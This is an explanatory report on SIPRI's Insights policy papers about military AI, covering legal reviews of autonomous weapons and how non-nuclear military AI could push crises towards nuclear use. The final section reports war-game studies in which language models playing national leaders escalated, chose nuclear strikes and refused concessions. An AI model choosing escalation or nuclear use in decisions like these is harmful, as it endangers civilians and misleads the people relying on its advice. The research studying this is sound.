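# SIPRI Insights on Peace and Security and its papers on military AI

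## What is SIPRI Insights on Peace and Security, and which of its papers are about AI?

SIPRI Insights on Peace and Security is a series of short policy papers from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The series has run since at least 2008 and covers the institute's whole field, including insecurity in Mali, Ethiopia's political transition, water shortages in the Middle East and nuclear restraint. Three of the papers are about military AI, which here means artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from logistics to targeting. One, from 2015, is about the legal checks that states must carry out on new weapons. The other two, from 2025, are about AI and nuclear weapons.

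SIPRI began in 1966 as a tribute to 150 years of unbroken peace in Sweden (SIPRI, 2008). It studies conflict, armaments, arms control and disarmament, and writes for policymakers, researchers, the media and the interested public. It relies on open sources, such as published budgets, treaty texts, official statements and press reports. This limits its work on military AI, because armed forces keep the details of their AI systems secret, especially around nuclear weapons. SIPRI can report what states declare and what outsiders have pieced together, but it has to reason about the rest.

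### Format, length and numbering

The papers' design has changed little in eighteen years. The earliest known issue, no. 2008/1 of September 2008, is *The Private Military Services Industry*, by Perlo-Freeman and Sköns (2008), a study of the companies that sell logistics, maintenance and armed security to governments. Like the newest papers, it has a summary in a column beside the opening paragraphs, sections numbered with Roman numerals, and footnotes with full references. The papers' conclusions usually include advice to governments or suggestions for later research. SIPRI posts the papers as free PDFs, and recent ones have a DOI, the permanent identifier that journals give their articles.

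These short papers vary in length. No. 2008/1 has about 70,000 characters, including notes. No. 2015/1, the first of the AI papers, has about 90,000, partly because of an annex on how individual countries review their weapons. No. 2025/06, the latest AI paper, has about 49,000 characters on 11 numbered pages. Three papers are too few to show a trend, but the extra length lets no. 2015/1 explain a legal procedure step by step, while no. 2025/06 names many risks and gives most of them a paragraph.

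Each paper's number consists of the year and a running count. The count sometimes coincides with the month of publication, as in no. 2023/09 (September 2023), no. 2025/03 (March 2025) and no. 2025/06 (June 2025). But no. 2024/01 dates from June 2024, and no. 2026/01, Cooper's *A Budget for a Fifth Year of War* (2026), from March 2026.

The count also shows roughly how many papers SIPRI publishes each year, which varies widely. In 2023 it had reached its ninth paper by September, but in 2015 it did not publish its first until November. It published six in 2025. On 31 October 2026, SIPRI's list of its newest Insights papers showed nothing between the June 2025 paper on AI and Cooper's study of the Russian budget. Only one more has followed, Liang and Tian's *Rising Military Spending in the Context of Falling Development Assistance* (2026), in October. SIPRI is still adding to the series, but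 slowly, and neither of the 2026 papers is about AI.

### The three papers on AI

*Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (Boulanin, 2015) argues that autonomy makes legal reviews of weapons harder and costlier, and that states should therefore share what they learn. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) examines what existing initiatives on military AI could contribute to rules for nuclear forces. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, 2025) then examines how AI outside the nuclear forces could still push a crisis towards nuclear use.

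| Number | Date | Authors | Funder | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015/1 | November 2015 | Boulanin | German Federal Foreign Office | Legal reviews of weapons with autonomous features |
| 2025/03 | March 2025 | Su, Chernavskikh and Wan | German Federal Foreign Office | Rules for AI in nuclear forces |
| 2025/06 | June 2025 | Chernavskikh and Palayer | Carnegie Corporation of New York | Non-nuclear military AI and nuclear escalation |

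The authors come from different parts of the institute. When the June 2025 paper appeared, Chernavskikh was a research assistant in SIPRI's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme and Palayer was a researcher in its Governance of Artificial Intelligence Programme. Su is a senior researcher in the China and Asia Security Programme, which may help explain why the March paper discusses a 2021 Chinese position paper alongside the American-led declaration on military AI. Boulanin has continued to work on the subject and was among the SIPRI experts who discussed nuclear arms control, military AI and space at the Swedish Parliament in June 2026.

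Another Insights paper, *Cyber Crossover and Its Escalatory Risks for Europe* (Saalman, Su and Saveleva Dovgal, 2023, no. 2023/09), is close to the topic but does not count as an AI paper, because its subject is malware and how companies and governments respond to it. It examines how the tools of cybercrime come to be used in cyberwarfare. Its cases include the ransomware attack that led Colonial Pipeline to shut the largest refined-oil pipeline in the United States for about six days in 2021. The German Federal Foreign Office also funded this paper. Outside the series, the same three researchers have written a SIPRI Research Report on the cyber postures of China, Russia, the United States and the European Union, and the Research Policy Paper *Enhancing Cyber Risk Reduction and the Role of the European Union* (2024).

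### Why readers mix up the formats

SIPRI publishes in at least eight formats and covers AI in most of them. The Yearbook is an annual volume on the previous year's developments. Its 57th edition, published in June 2026, has a free chapter on AI and international peace and security, according to SIPRI's newsletter of that month. Reports are the long studies. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, which Boulanin and four colleagues published in June 2020, is more than 100 pages long. Both of the 2025 Insights papers rely on it, and Chernavskikh and Palayer take their definition of strategic stability from it.

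Background Papers can prepare for later work. Chernavskikh's, from September 2024, surveyed the potential of AI for nuclear weapons and what was practical. Fact Sheets present data. Essays and Topical Backgrounders are commentaries tied more closely to current events, and recent ones on SIPRI's website cover the China–USA summit of September 2026 and export controls on AI models. Research Policy Papers are probably the hardest to distinguish from Insights papers, because the same people write both, on related subjects.

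SIPRI's list of its AI publications also makes it hard to tell which ones are Insights papers. The list has 23 entries from May 2019 to February 2026, and each gives the authors, title and month but not the format. It includes the two Insights papers of 2025, but most of the others are in other formats, including reports, edited volumes, a Background Paper and papers from an EU research consortium. Chernavskikh and Palayer's Insights paper appears next to Blanchard and Bruun's comparison of autonomous weapons with AI decision aids, which also came out in June 2025 but is not part of the series. Su led a follow-up on AI and nuclear governance in October 2025, which is also outside the series.

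A publication's label can also differ between SIPRI's pages. A study of men and boys in peace policy is labelled a Research Policy Paper in SIPRI's March 2026 newsletter but is listed under "Policy reports" in the publications catalogue. The title page is the safe way to identify an Insights paper, because it carries the series name and the paper's number.

The Insights series alone gives a thin and dated sample of SIPRI's views on military AI. There are no known Insights papers on AI between November 2015 and March 2025, or after June 2025. SIPRI's main studies of AI and nuclear risk came out during the first gap, as reports and edited volumes. In March 2026, SIPRI briefed diplomats at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva with a new report, Goussac and Boulanin's *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, rather than an Insights paper.

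### Review, editing and money

An Insights paper has a different standing from a journal article. No. 2025/06 has no statement about peer review. A footnote in no. 2015/1 mentions people who "provided input or comments", but doesn't identify them or explain how the process worked. The main safeguard for readers is the footnotes, which cite documents that anyone can check.

The papers' notes are worth using because the editing misses some errors. Su and colleagues date the second REAIM summit, an international conference on responsible military AI, to November 2024 in their text but give the correct dates, 9–10 September 2024, in their notes. Cooper dates the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine to 22 February 2022, two days early. Neither error affects the papers' arguments.

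All three AI papers name their funder on the first page. In two of them, Boulanin's 2015 paper and the one by Chernavskikh and Palayer, the writers also accept sole responsibility for the text. Boulanin adds that the paper's views are separate from those of its funder, the German Federal Foreign Office. Such disclaimers are easy to write, though, and the ministry also financed the expert seminar in Stockholm on which Boulanin based the paper. Germany was one of six states that took part in the seminar, along with France, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Boulanin lists eight clear supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons at the time, among them Cuba, Egypt and Pakistan, and none of them took part.

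That narrowed the range of government views the paper could draw on. It is weak evidence of stronger influence, such as a funder dictating conclusions. Funding more likely affected the choice of questions. A single foreign ministry paid for two of the three AI papers, and without that money SIPRI might have written about something else or in another format.

The Swedish government appoints SIPRI's Governing Board, which makes strategic decisions about the research agenda and finances, according to SIPRI's May 2026 newsletter. SIPRI describes itself as independent, which in practice means that the government chooses the board, outside funders support particular projects, and the researchers are responsible for their own conclusions.

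### Terms

Several terms in the three papers have narrower meanings than they might seem to. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, covers the people, procedures and equipment that detect an attack and pass on a decision to use nuclear weapons. Strategic stability is a situation in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first. It depends heavily on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked. A state whose missile submarines would survive a surprise attack has little reason to fire early, and its enemy has little reason to launch such an attack.

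A decision-support system is software that describes a situation, predicts events or recommends actions to a human who decides. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, though states disagree on the exact definition. The difference can be smaller in practice because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. For example, an officer may formally make each decision but approve every target the software proposes.

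International humanitarian law limits how the parties to a war may fight. The rule of distinction requires them to direct attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and precaution requires commanders to take feasible steps to spare civilians. In an Article 36 review, a state checks whether a new weapon complies with this and other international law, as required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions.

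## Can legal reviews keep autonomous weapons within the law?

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. At first only a few states were ready to consider a ban, but most accepted that nobody should use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with existing law. Several governments, including Germany, Sweden, the UK and the US, stressed the importance of Article 36 reviews. In no. 2015/1, Boulanin examines whether these reviews can keep autonomous weapons within the law. SIPRI launched the paper in Geneva on the day the treaty's parties were due to decide whether to hold more formal talks.

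The paper draws on a seminar in Stockholm on 29–30 September 2015, where six states compared their experience of legal reviews. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, so readers can't tell which government reported which difficulty. The paper's main conclusion is that reviewing an autonomous weapon depends on technical tests that few states can afford to carry out alone.

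### How a review works

Article 36 applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The protocol does not define these terms. Boulanin reports a reading in which "means" includes equipment that affects a force's ability to attack, even if it is not itself a weapon. Under this reading, for instance, a surveillance system needs a review if it processes information for targeting. A state also needs to review a weapon it buys abroad for the first time, and an old weapon after a change that could alter its effects. Reviewers need to consider only normal or expected use, because people can misuse almost any weapon.

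The legal assessment has three steps, which come from a 2006 guide by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC):

1. The reviewers look for a specific treaty or customary rule that bans or restricts the weapon or the way the state plans to use it.
2. If they find none, they apply the general rules. These forbid weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, that strike soldiers and civilians without distinction, or that do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment.
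3. If no treaty or customary rule settles the matter, they turn to the Martens Clause, an old provision that appeals to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

For autonomous weapons, Boulanin adds distinction, proportionality and precaution to the general rules. These three principles normally bind the people who plan and carry out an attack. A reviewer assessing a rifle can largely leave distinction to the soldier, who chooses the target. When the weapon chooses the target, the user's compliance depends on how well the software works, so the reviewer has to examine the software before anyone uses the weapon.

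The Martens Clause is harder to apply because lawyers disagree about whether it is a test for new weapons or only a guide to how the law should develop. Human Rights Watch argued that many people find fully autonomous weapons unacceptable under the clause's principles, while others wanted to judge each weapon separately.

Boulanin turns this into a checklist. The reviewer first asks whether the weapon can comply with international law in normal use and, if it selects and fires at targets by itself, whether it can respect distinction, proportionality and precaution. If not, the reviewer asks what restrictions would make its use lawful; if so, the reviewer asks how far automation improves on existing weapons. The reviewer then considers the target's rights to life and dignity, the Martens Clause, and whether an unlawful killing could leave nobody responsible. Finally, the reviewer asks whether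 future law is likely to prohibit the weapon.

Parts of this list go beyond what Article 36 clearly requires. States disagree about whether human rights law belongs in a review, and the article doesn't require them to predict new law. Sweden and the UK find such predictions useful, but Belgium's reviewers do not, according to *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a SIPRI Background Paper on nine countries' procedures. Two careful reviews of the same weapon could therefore reach different results.

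Reviewers also tend to impose conditions on weapons rather than ban them. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that reviewers in the Netherlands have approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without restrictions. The conditions go into operating instructions or directives that bind the armed forces.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

British military doctrine from 2011 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems with a human level of "situation understanding" and called anything simpler automated. A US directive from 2012 counted a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it could select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if a supervisor could override it. Several weapons that existed in 2015 met the American definition, but none met the British one. Disputed cases include the US Phalanx, which defends ships against missiles, and the UK's Brimstone anti-tank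 missile.

Article 36 covers every new weapon, so a weapon needs a review whether or not it is labelled autonomous. Boulanin considers it more useful to look at separate functions, such as navigation, target tracking and weapon release, than to sort whole weapons into classes. But if a state has a special policy on autonomous weapons, as the US does, its reviewers need to know when that policy applies. In a treaty, the definition could determine which weapons are covered. A ban that used the British wording would not have applied to any weapon then in service.

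### The testing problem

Target recognition in weapons was still crude in 2015. Automated sentry guns could not tell a soldier from a civilian, some munitions recognised vehicles only by their shape, and landmines responded to weight. No weapon could weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, as proportionality requires. Armed forces could still use such systems lawfully in simple surroundings where civilians were unlikely to be present. Blanchard writes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that the war between Russia and Ukraine has since made these weapons "a battlefield reality".

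Testers have to find out more than whether the weapon hits the right things. They also need to know whether a trained operator can understand it and override it, how often its critical functions fail, and what would happen after a cyberattack. Boulanin describes several reasons why this is difficult:

- **Complexity.** Testers must check the sensors and the software separately and then the whole system. The software may have millions of lines of code, too many for a reviewer to check afterwards. The weapon may also rely on satellites or ground radar, so testers have to consider what happens when those fail.
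- **Unpredictable behaviour.** Programmers build the software on assumptions about the world. If an event falls outside those assumptions, the weapon may react in a way nobody foresaw. A US Air Force report from 2011 blamed a lack of suitable testing methods for keeping all but fairly low levels of autonomy from certification.
- **Cost.** Testing gets more expensive as weapons get more complex. States that buy weapons off the shelf are particularly likely to lack the money or expertise.
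- **No agreed pass mark.** A sensor might recognise a lawful target 80% of the time or 100% of the time. No general standard says which score is good enough, because it depends on the target, the weapon's effects and the place of use.

An invented example shows why the place of use matters so much. Suppose a sensor recognises 90% of tanks and wrongly flags 2% of civilian vehicles as tanks. An army uses it in two places, each with 10 enemy tanks.

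| Place | Civilian vehicles | Tanks flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Civilian share of flagged vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinly populated front | 200 | 9 | 4 | 4 of 13 (31%) |
| Outskirts of a town | 1,000 | 9 | 20 | 20 of 29 (69%) |

The sensor is equally accurate in both places, but the civilian share of flagged vehicles rises with the number of civilian vehicles present. With *T* tanks and *C* civilian vehicles, that share is 0.02*C* / (0.9*T* + 0.02*C*). To do as well near the town as at the front, the sensor would have to wrongly flag only 0.4% of civilian vehicles. The same weapon may thus be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. The percentages alone don't determine whether it is lawful, since even the 4 in 13 at the front may be too many if the weapon fires without a human check. But a reviewer could approve the weapon for empty country and forbid its use near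 towns.

Even the 2% is only an estimate. If testers show the sensor 150 civilian vehicles and it flags none, the true error rate could still be as high as about 2% at the usual 95% confidence level. That calculation assumes the test vehicles resemble those on the battlefield. Snow, smoke or an unfamiliar model of truck could make the real rate much higher.

### How many states carry out reviews

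Of the 174 states that were party to Additional Protocol I in 2015, only 12 to 15 (less than 9%) were known to have a way of reviewing weapons. In SIPRI's press release for the paper, Boulanin put the number at "fewer than 20". The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*, an undated article from an Australian policy site, gives the same figure and names only Australia and New Zealand in the Asia-Pacific region. There is no known count for 2025 or 2026. States don't have to announce their reviews, so the real number may be higher.

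Some governments may not know about the obligation to review weapons, and others lack money or lawyers. A government without an arms industry may also assume that the country selling the weapon has already checked it. But that is a poor reason to skip its own review, because the seller may have signed different treaties and may expect to use the weapon in different conditions.

States with a review procedure organise it differently. Sweden has had a formal review body since 1974, three years before Article 36 existed. It is independent of the government and examines about two or three weapons a year, but it can only advise. In the Netherlands the defence minister makes the final decision, which binds the armed forces. Germany's procedure seems to have become stricter. The 2015 paper describes the findings of the German steering group as non-binding recommendations, while Boulanin and Verbruggen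 describe them as binding unless overruled. The 2015 paper also dates the group to March 2005, whereas Boulanin and Verbruggen date it to March 2015.

### What the paper recommends

Boulanin advises states to start a review as early as possible, even while still studying a new weapon, and to continue it until the weapon is in service. Reviewers who start early can ask for design changes before production makes them expensive. A written record of the review helps to keep later users from ignoring its restrictions.

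The paper also recommends that lawyers work with engineers, doctors and military officers, that lawyers have some technical training, and that engineers learn what the law requires. To reduce costs, a state could use computer simulations or let the manufacturer run tests under agreed conditions, as the US does with a military adviser present. But a manufacturer wants its product to pass, and a simulation can contain the same wrong assumptions as the weapon.

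The central recommendation is that states share information about their reviews. Allies could develop test methods together, and states could publish how their reviews work without revealing what they decided about particular weapons. Boulanin expects this openness to help other states set up their own procedures and eventually lead to common guidance. Sharing procedures is probably realistic, since nine countries were willing to describe theirs in the 2017 compendium. Sharing test results is less realistic, because states keep weapon software secret and may fear liability if they disclose their findings.

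### Objections to relying on reviews

Each state reviews its own weapons, mostly in secret, and no international body checks the results. A defence ministry that wants a weapon may therefore also be the one deciding whether it is lawful. According to the ICRC, though, other parties to the protocol can ask a state about its review procedures, and in Sweden anyone can request unclassified decisions and documents. This helps outsiders see whether a state has a serious procedure, but they still can't tell whether it judged a particular weapon correctly.

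Some states have suggested that action on national reviews could be a basis for dealing with autonomous weapons. In *Article 36 reviews and addressing Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a briefing for the disarmament group Article 36, Minor (2016) calls better and wider reviews "welcome and necessary". Supporters of a treaty can agree and still find reviews insufficient. Reviewers mainly apply the rules that already bind their state, so if those rules allow a machine to select human targets, an honest review may approve a weapon that does so.

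The best reply is that a treaty would need reviews too. Reviewers would check for a new ban in the first step, when they look for specific prohibitions, and states without a review procedure would struggle to apply the ban. Reviews can also start now, while a treaty may take years. But neither point is an argument against a treaty, and governments that oppose one can use reviews as a reason to wait.

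Weapons with software that learns pose a different problem because they may change after approval. Major modifications should already lead to a new review. In Belgium and the Netherlands, reviewers can also reopen a case when new information appears, and the Dutch can make a later review a condition of approval. These rules work well for updates installed deliberately, but less well if the weapon adapts in the field, where people may not notice the change until it causes harm. A reviewer could require the software to stop learning before deployment, but the weapon would then lose some of the adaptability that makes it attractive.

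### How later SIPRI work extends the argument

The SIPRI report *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, June 2025) compares the risks of autonomous weapons with those of decision-support systems. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a soldier may kill at once, while a person still has to believe and act on the same mistake if a decision-support system makes it. But this difference can disappear in practice. The US Patriot missile system, for example, has both a manual mode and an "auto-fire" mode.

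The same report finds it unclear how far Article 36 covers decision-support systems. The 2015 paper's surveillance example suggests that the article should cover systems that process information for targeting. *International Law and Weapons Review*, a book on Article 36, also argues that the article is broad enough to cover a wide range of military systems. If states exclude decision-support software, they could carefully review a missile without reviewing the program that chose its target.

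In August 2025 SIPRI published Bruun and Bo's report *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*. Bias is a problem for testing because an average error rate can hide it. In the invented example, the 1,000 civilian vehicles near the town might be 900 cars and 100 tractors. If the sensor wrongly flagged 1% of the cars and 11% of the tractors, its overall error rate would still be 2%, but a tractor driver would be eleven times as likely as a car driver to be wrongly flagged. Blanchard and Bruun note that biases in AI can also affect people differently by gender and race.

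Blanchard and Goussac interviewed officials from all of the UN's regional groups for their September 2025 SIPRI report, *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They found that governments privately consider timing, legitimacy and which states would join an agreement, among other things, while the public debate can look like a simple choice for or against a treaty. They advise states to be more open about their positions and to connect the talks with wider discussions of military AI. Their advice on openness resembles that of the 2015 paper, but applies to diplomacy as well as to legal reviews.

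Goussac and Boulanin's February 2026 SIPRI report, *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, covers the procurement stage, which the 2015 paper had already identified as a good time for legal checks. A government has the most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract, when it can demand the test data and advance notice of software changes that its reviewers will need. The supplier has less reason to cooperate once the weapons have arrived.

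### The UN talks in late 2026

The CCW talks became more formal after the 2015 paper. In 2016 the treaty's parties set up a group of governmental experts, which adopted 11 guiding principles in 2019, including that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The group did not agree on whether a treaty should follow. In 2024 the UN secretary-general called for a treaty by 2026, and the group began work on a draft, or "rolling text". Blanchard and Goussac recommend building on this text whatever form an agreement takes.

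The group's mandate was due to end in 2026, and the treaty's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva that November to decide what came next. Midway through, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the parties take decisions by consensus, so a few opponents can block negotiations. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the conference failed to agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and renewed its call for binding rules. For now, the state that wants a new autonomous weapon remains responsible for checking that it is legal, and few states are known to have a procedure for doing so.

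## How could AI outside nuclear forces make nuclear war more likely?

A lawful weapon can still make nuclear war more likely, because legal reviewers assess what it does to its targets and to civilians, not how a nuclear-armed opponent might react to it. In no. 2025/06, Chernavskikh and Palayer describe two ways that military AI used outside nuclear forces could push a crisis towards nuclear use. It could mislead or rush decision makers, and it could help one side find and destroy the other's nuclear weapons.

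### How a conventional war could turn nuclear

Chernavskikh and Palayer distinguish between deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation. A state escalates deliberately if, for example, it fires first because it expects a nuclear attack, or uses nuclear weapons to stop a conventional offensive. Escalation is inadvertent when a state crosses an opponent's threshold without expecting to. For example, it might bomb a radar site to protect its aircraft without realising that the opponent needs the radar to detect nuclear missiles. Accidental escalation results from a mistake or an unauthorised act. These kinds can overlap, as when an accidental false warning leads a leader to deliberately fire first.

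Armed forces could put AI into NC3 (the systems for detecting an attack and passing on a nuclear decision), into the vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons, or into conventional forces. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate by itself, is one such delivery vehicle. Chernavskikh and Palayer focus on conventional forces, partly because researchers have studied AI there less. It can also affect a nuclear decision even if a state keeps its promise of human control over nuclear weapons.

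American practice supports this choice. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is mainly adopting AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, while its use in nuclear operations "is clearly taking a back seat". US forces have already used AI for intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran.

AI outside nuclear forces affects the risk of nuclear war largely because nuclear and conventional forces share equipment, which is called entanglement. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander system launches missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. A state might use AI to carry out a cyberattack on a satellite that supports both kinds of forces, seeking only an advantage in a conventional battle. Its opponent couldn't be sure of that and might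 respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

Entanglement is older than AI, but AI adds to the danger if either side believes that it makes such attacks more likely to succeed. In the SIPRI Research Policy Paper *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Wan (2026) finds that the new risks from growing interaction between nuclear and non-nuclear capabilities have not been thoroughly explored in national policies or multilateral forums.

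Two recent conflicts included attacks on forces with nuclear roles. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the press release for its latest Yearbook. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) mentions the Indian attack in a passage on AI-enabled targeting, but SIPRI's account of the attack does not mention AI.

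Neither conflict turned nuclear, and SIPRI reports that India and Pakistan both took steps to avoid escalation. An attack on a nuclear-related target therefore doesn't automatically lead to nuclear use. But neither attacker seems to have come close to destroying its opponent's ability to retaliate, so these cases are weak evidence of what would happen if one did.

### Decision-support systems

Chernavskikh and Palayer classify decision-support systems as descriptive, predictive or prescriptive. A descriptive system can influence a decision even though it recommends nothing. For instance, a map that shows every unidentified aircraft in red may make an attack look more certain than it is.

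Many of these systems are opaque, so a commander may see a recommendation without learning which facts the system left out. Other technical weaknesses of AI include bias and brittleness, which is the tendency to fail in unfamiliar conditions. The sources that no. 2025/06 cites for AI's technical weaknesses include Chernavskikh's SIPRI Background Paper *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (September 2024). An opponent could also feed a system false data or disable it at a critical moment.

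Automation bias makes these errors more dangerous, because people may act on an output without checking it. Understanding the software only partly helps, because an officer who knows exactly how a system works may still lack the time to check its output, or the data may be too complex. The fluency of systems that respond in ordinary language can also lead users to overestimate them.

AI can also help one side plan its conventional strikes faster, which leaves the other less time to work out whether its nuclear forces are among the targets. The Arms Control Association adds that commanders under pressure may receive lists of options that leave out more creative solutions.

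Chernavskikh and Palayer consider predictions about people especially unreliable. Software can calculate where a ballistic missile will land because the missile follows physical laws. It is much harder to infer from a government's actions whether it is bluffing, and nuclear deterrence depends on judging such intentions.

They illustrate the value of human judgement with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a satellite warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov judged the alarm false, partly because a real first strike would probably have involved far more missiles. Ground radar did not confirm the launches. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the false alarm.

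The Petrov example comes from nuclear early warning, which the paper otherwise leaves aside. It is also weaker evidence for human judgement in general than it seems, because another officer might have reported an attack. Petrov had a reason to doubt the satellites, and a second source did not support their warning, so the case is at least as good an argument for checking several independent systems, which Chernavskikh and Palayer also recommend.

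### Finding and destroying nuclear forces

The second danger comes from weapons with counterforce potential, which can attack an opponent's military forces, including its nuclear forces. AI can help find mobile missile launchers in surveillance data, select targets and guide weapons to them. If a state fears losing its second-strike capability this way, it may use its nuclear weapons in a crisis before they are destroyed. Its opponent may also become bolder if it expects a conventional attack on those weapons to work.

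The more launchers a force has, the more likely it is that at least one survives an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker strikes each of *n* launchers once and destroys each with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is then 1 − *p*ⁿ.

| Mobile launchers | Chance of destroying each | Average number of survivors | Chance that at least one survives |
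|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 2 | 88% |
| 20 | 99% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 100 | 90% | 10 | More than 99.9% |
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 63% |

If better tracking raises the attacker's success rate against each launcher from 90% to 99%, the smaller force would have an 82% chance of losing all 20 of its launchers, when before it would probably have kept at least one. The larger force would still probably keep at least one. The smaller force's 18% chance of being able to retaliate might be enough to deter the attacker, since a single nuclear missile could destroy a city. But the high risk of losing every launcher gives the smaller force's owner a strong reason to fire early.

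Real strikes would not be independent. If they all relied on one tracking network that had a 99% chance of working and otherwise failed completely, the chance that any launcher survived would be 1%, whether there were 20 launchers or 100. The attacker also couldn't be sure of its success rate beforehand, which may discourage an attack.

Chernavskikh and Palayer accept that large, varied arsenals will probably remain fairly secure in the near term. Even with AI, an attacker would need enough weapons to destroy submarines, missile silos and several airbases. They expect the pressure to fall on states with smaller, less varied forces, such as India, North Korea and Pakistan. SIPRI estimates that North Korea has about 60 warheads, while Russia and the United States hold around 83% of the world's roughly 9,745 stockpiled warheads.

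States may react to an opponent's military AI before it works. In *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020), Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues warned that a state might feel threatened merely by an opponent's investment in AI, even for non-nuclear purposes. Chernavskikh and Palayer think such fears are probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up, because American conventional weapons are already advanced and will become more autonomous. This is plausible but hard to confirm, and Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes China's motives as still uncertain.

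### Why the risk differs between countries

Russia and the United States keep some nuclear forces ready to launch within minutes. If an AI system wrongly reported an attack, their leaders would have little time to discover the mistake. A state that stores its warheads away from its missiles needs longer to launch, so its leaders would have more time to discover such a mistake.

Chernavskikh and Palayer write that China and India typically store warheads separately from missiles. In its 2026 release, however, SIPRI reports that both may now occasionally keep a small number of warheads mounted on missiles in peacetime. It estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert worldwide.

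China and India also have no-first-use policies, under which they would use nuclear weapons only after a nuclear attack. Such a policy may make a state less inclined to escalate during a conventional war. It offers less protection against a false report that a nuclear attack has already begun.

The risk also depends on how many people must agree to a launch. In France, Russia and the United States the leader can decide alone, while China may require a collective decision. Chernavskikh and Palayer suggest that requiring approval at several levels could catch technical failures and human biases. That would work best if the people involved had separate sources of information, because if they all saw the same AI-generated assessment, they might all make the same mistake.

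Geography can raise or lower the risk of nuclear war. India and Pakistan are neighbours, so missiles would arrive quickly and leave little time to assess a warning. But each might hesitate to use nuclear weapons because the fallout could reach its own territory.

### Do language models escalate more than people?

Chernavskikh and Palayer describe only one experiment, and it concerns large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They write that in a 2024 study the models "often chose more escalatory options than human participants". But the study they cite, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, had no human participants.

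Rivera and colleagues created eight imaginary countries and had a language model run all of them for 14 turns, each representing a day. The countries could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, one neutral, one beginning with an invasion and one beginning with a cyberattack, and ran each combination ten times. They scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike.

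All five models escalated to some degree. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose the most, from 10.15 to 26.02, and nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of its actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 chose no nuclear strikes in any scenario, but a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training chose them about 7% of the time. Rivera and colleagues mention people only when comparing these results with earlier war games, in which human players tended to be more cautious.

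Two of the same researchers, Lamparth and Schneider, also worked on *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), which compared models with people. It gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. On the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to order troops to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely than the experts to use a new AI weapon for targeting. The game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether models are more likely than people to use nuclear weapons.

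Newer models have produced very different results in different tests. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in 64% of its games, Gemini in 79% and Claude in 86%. GPT-5.2 did so in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Full-scale nuclear war was rare, but no model made a concession, even when it was losing.

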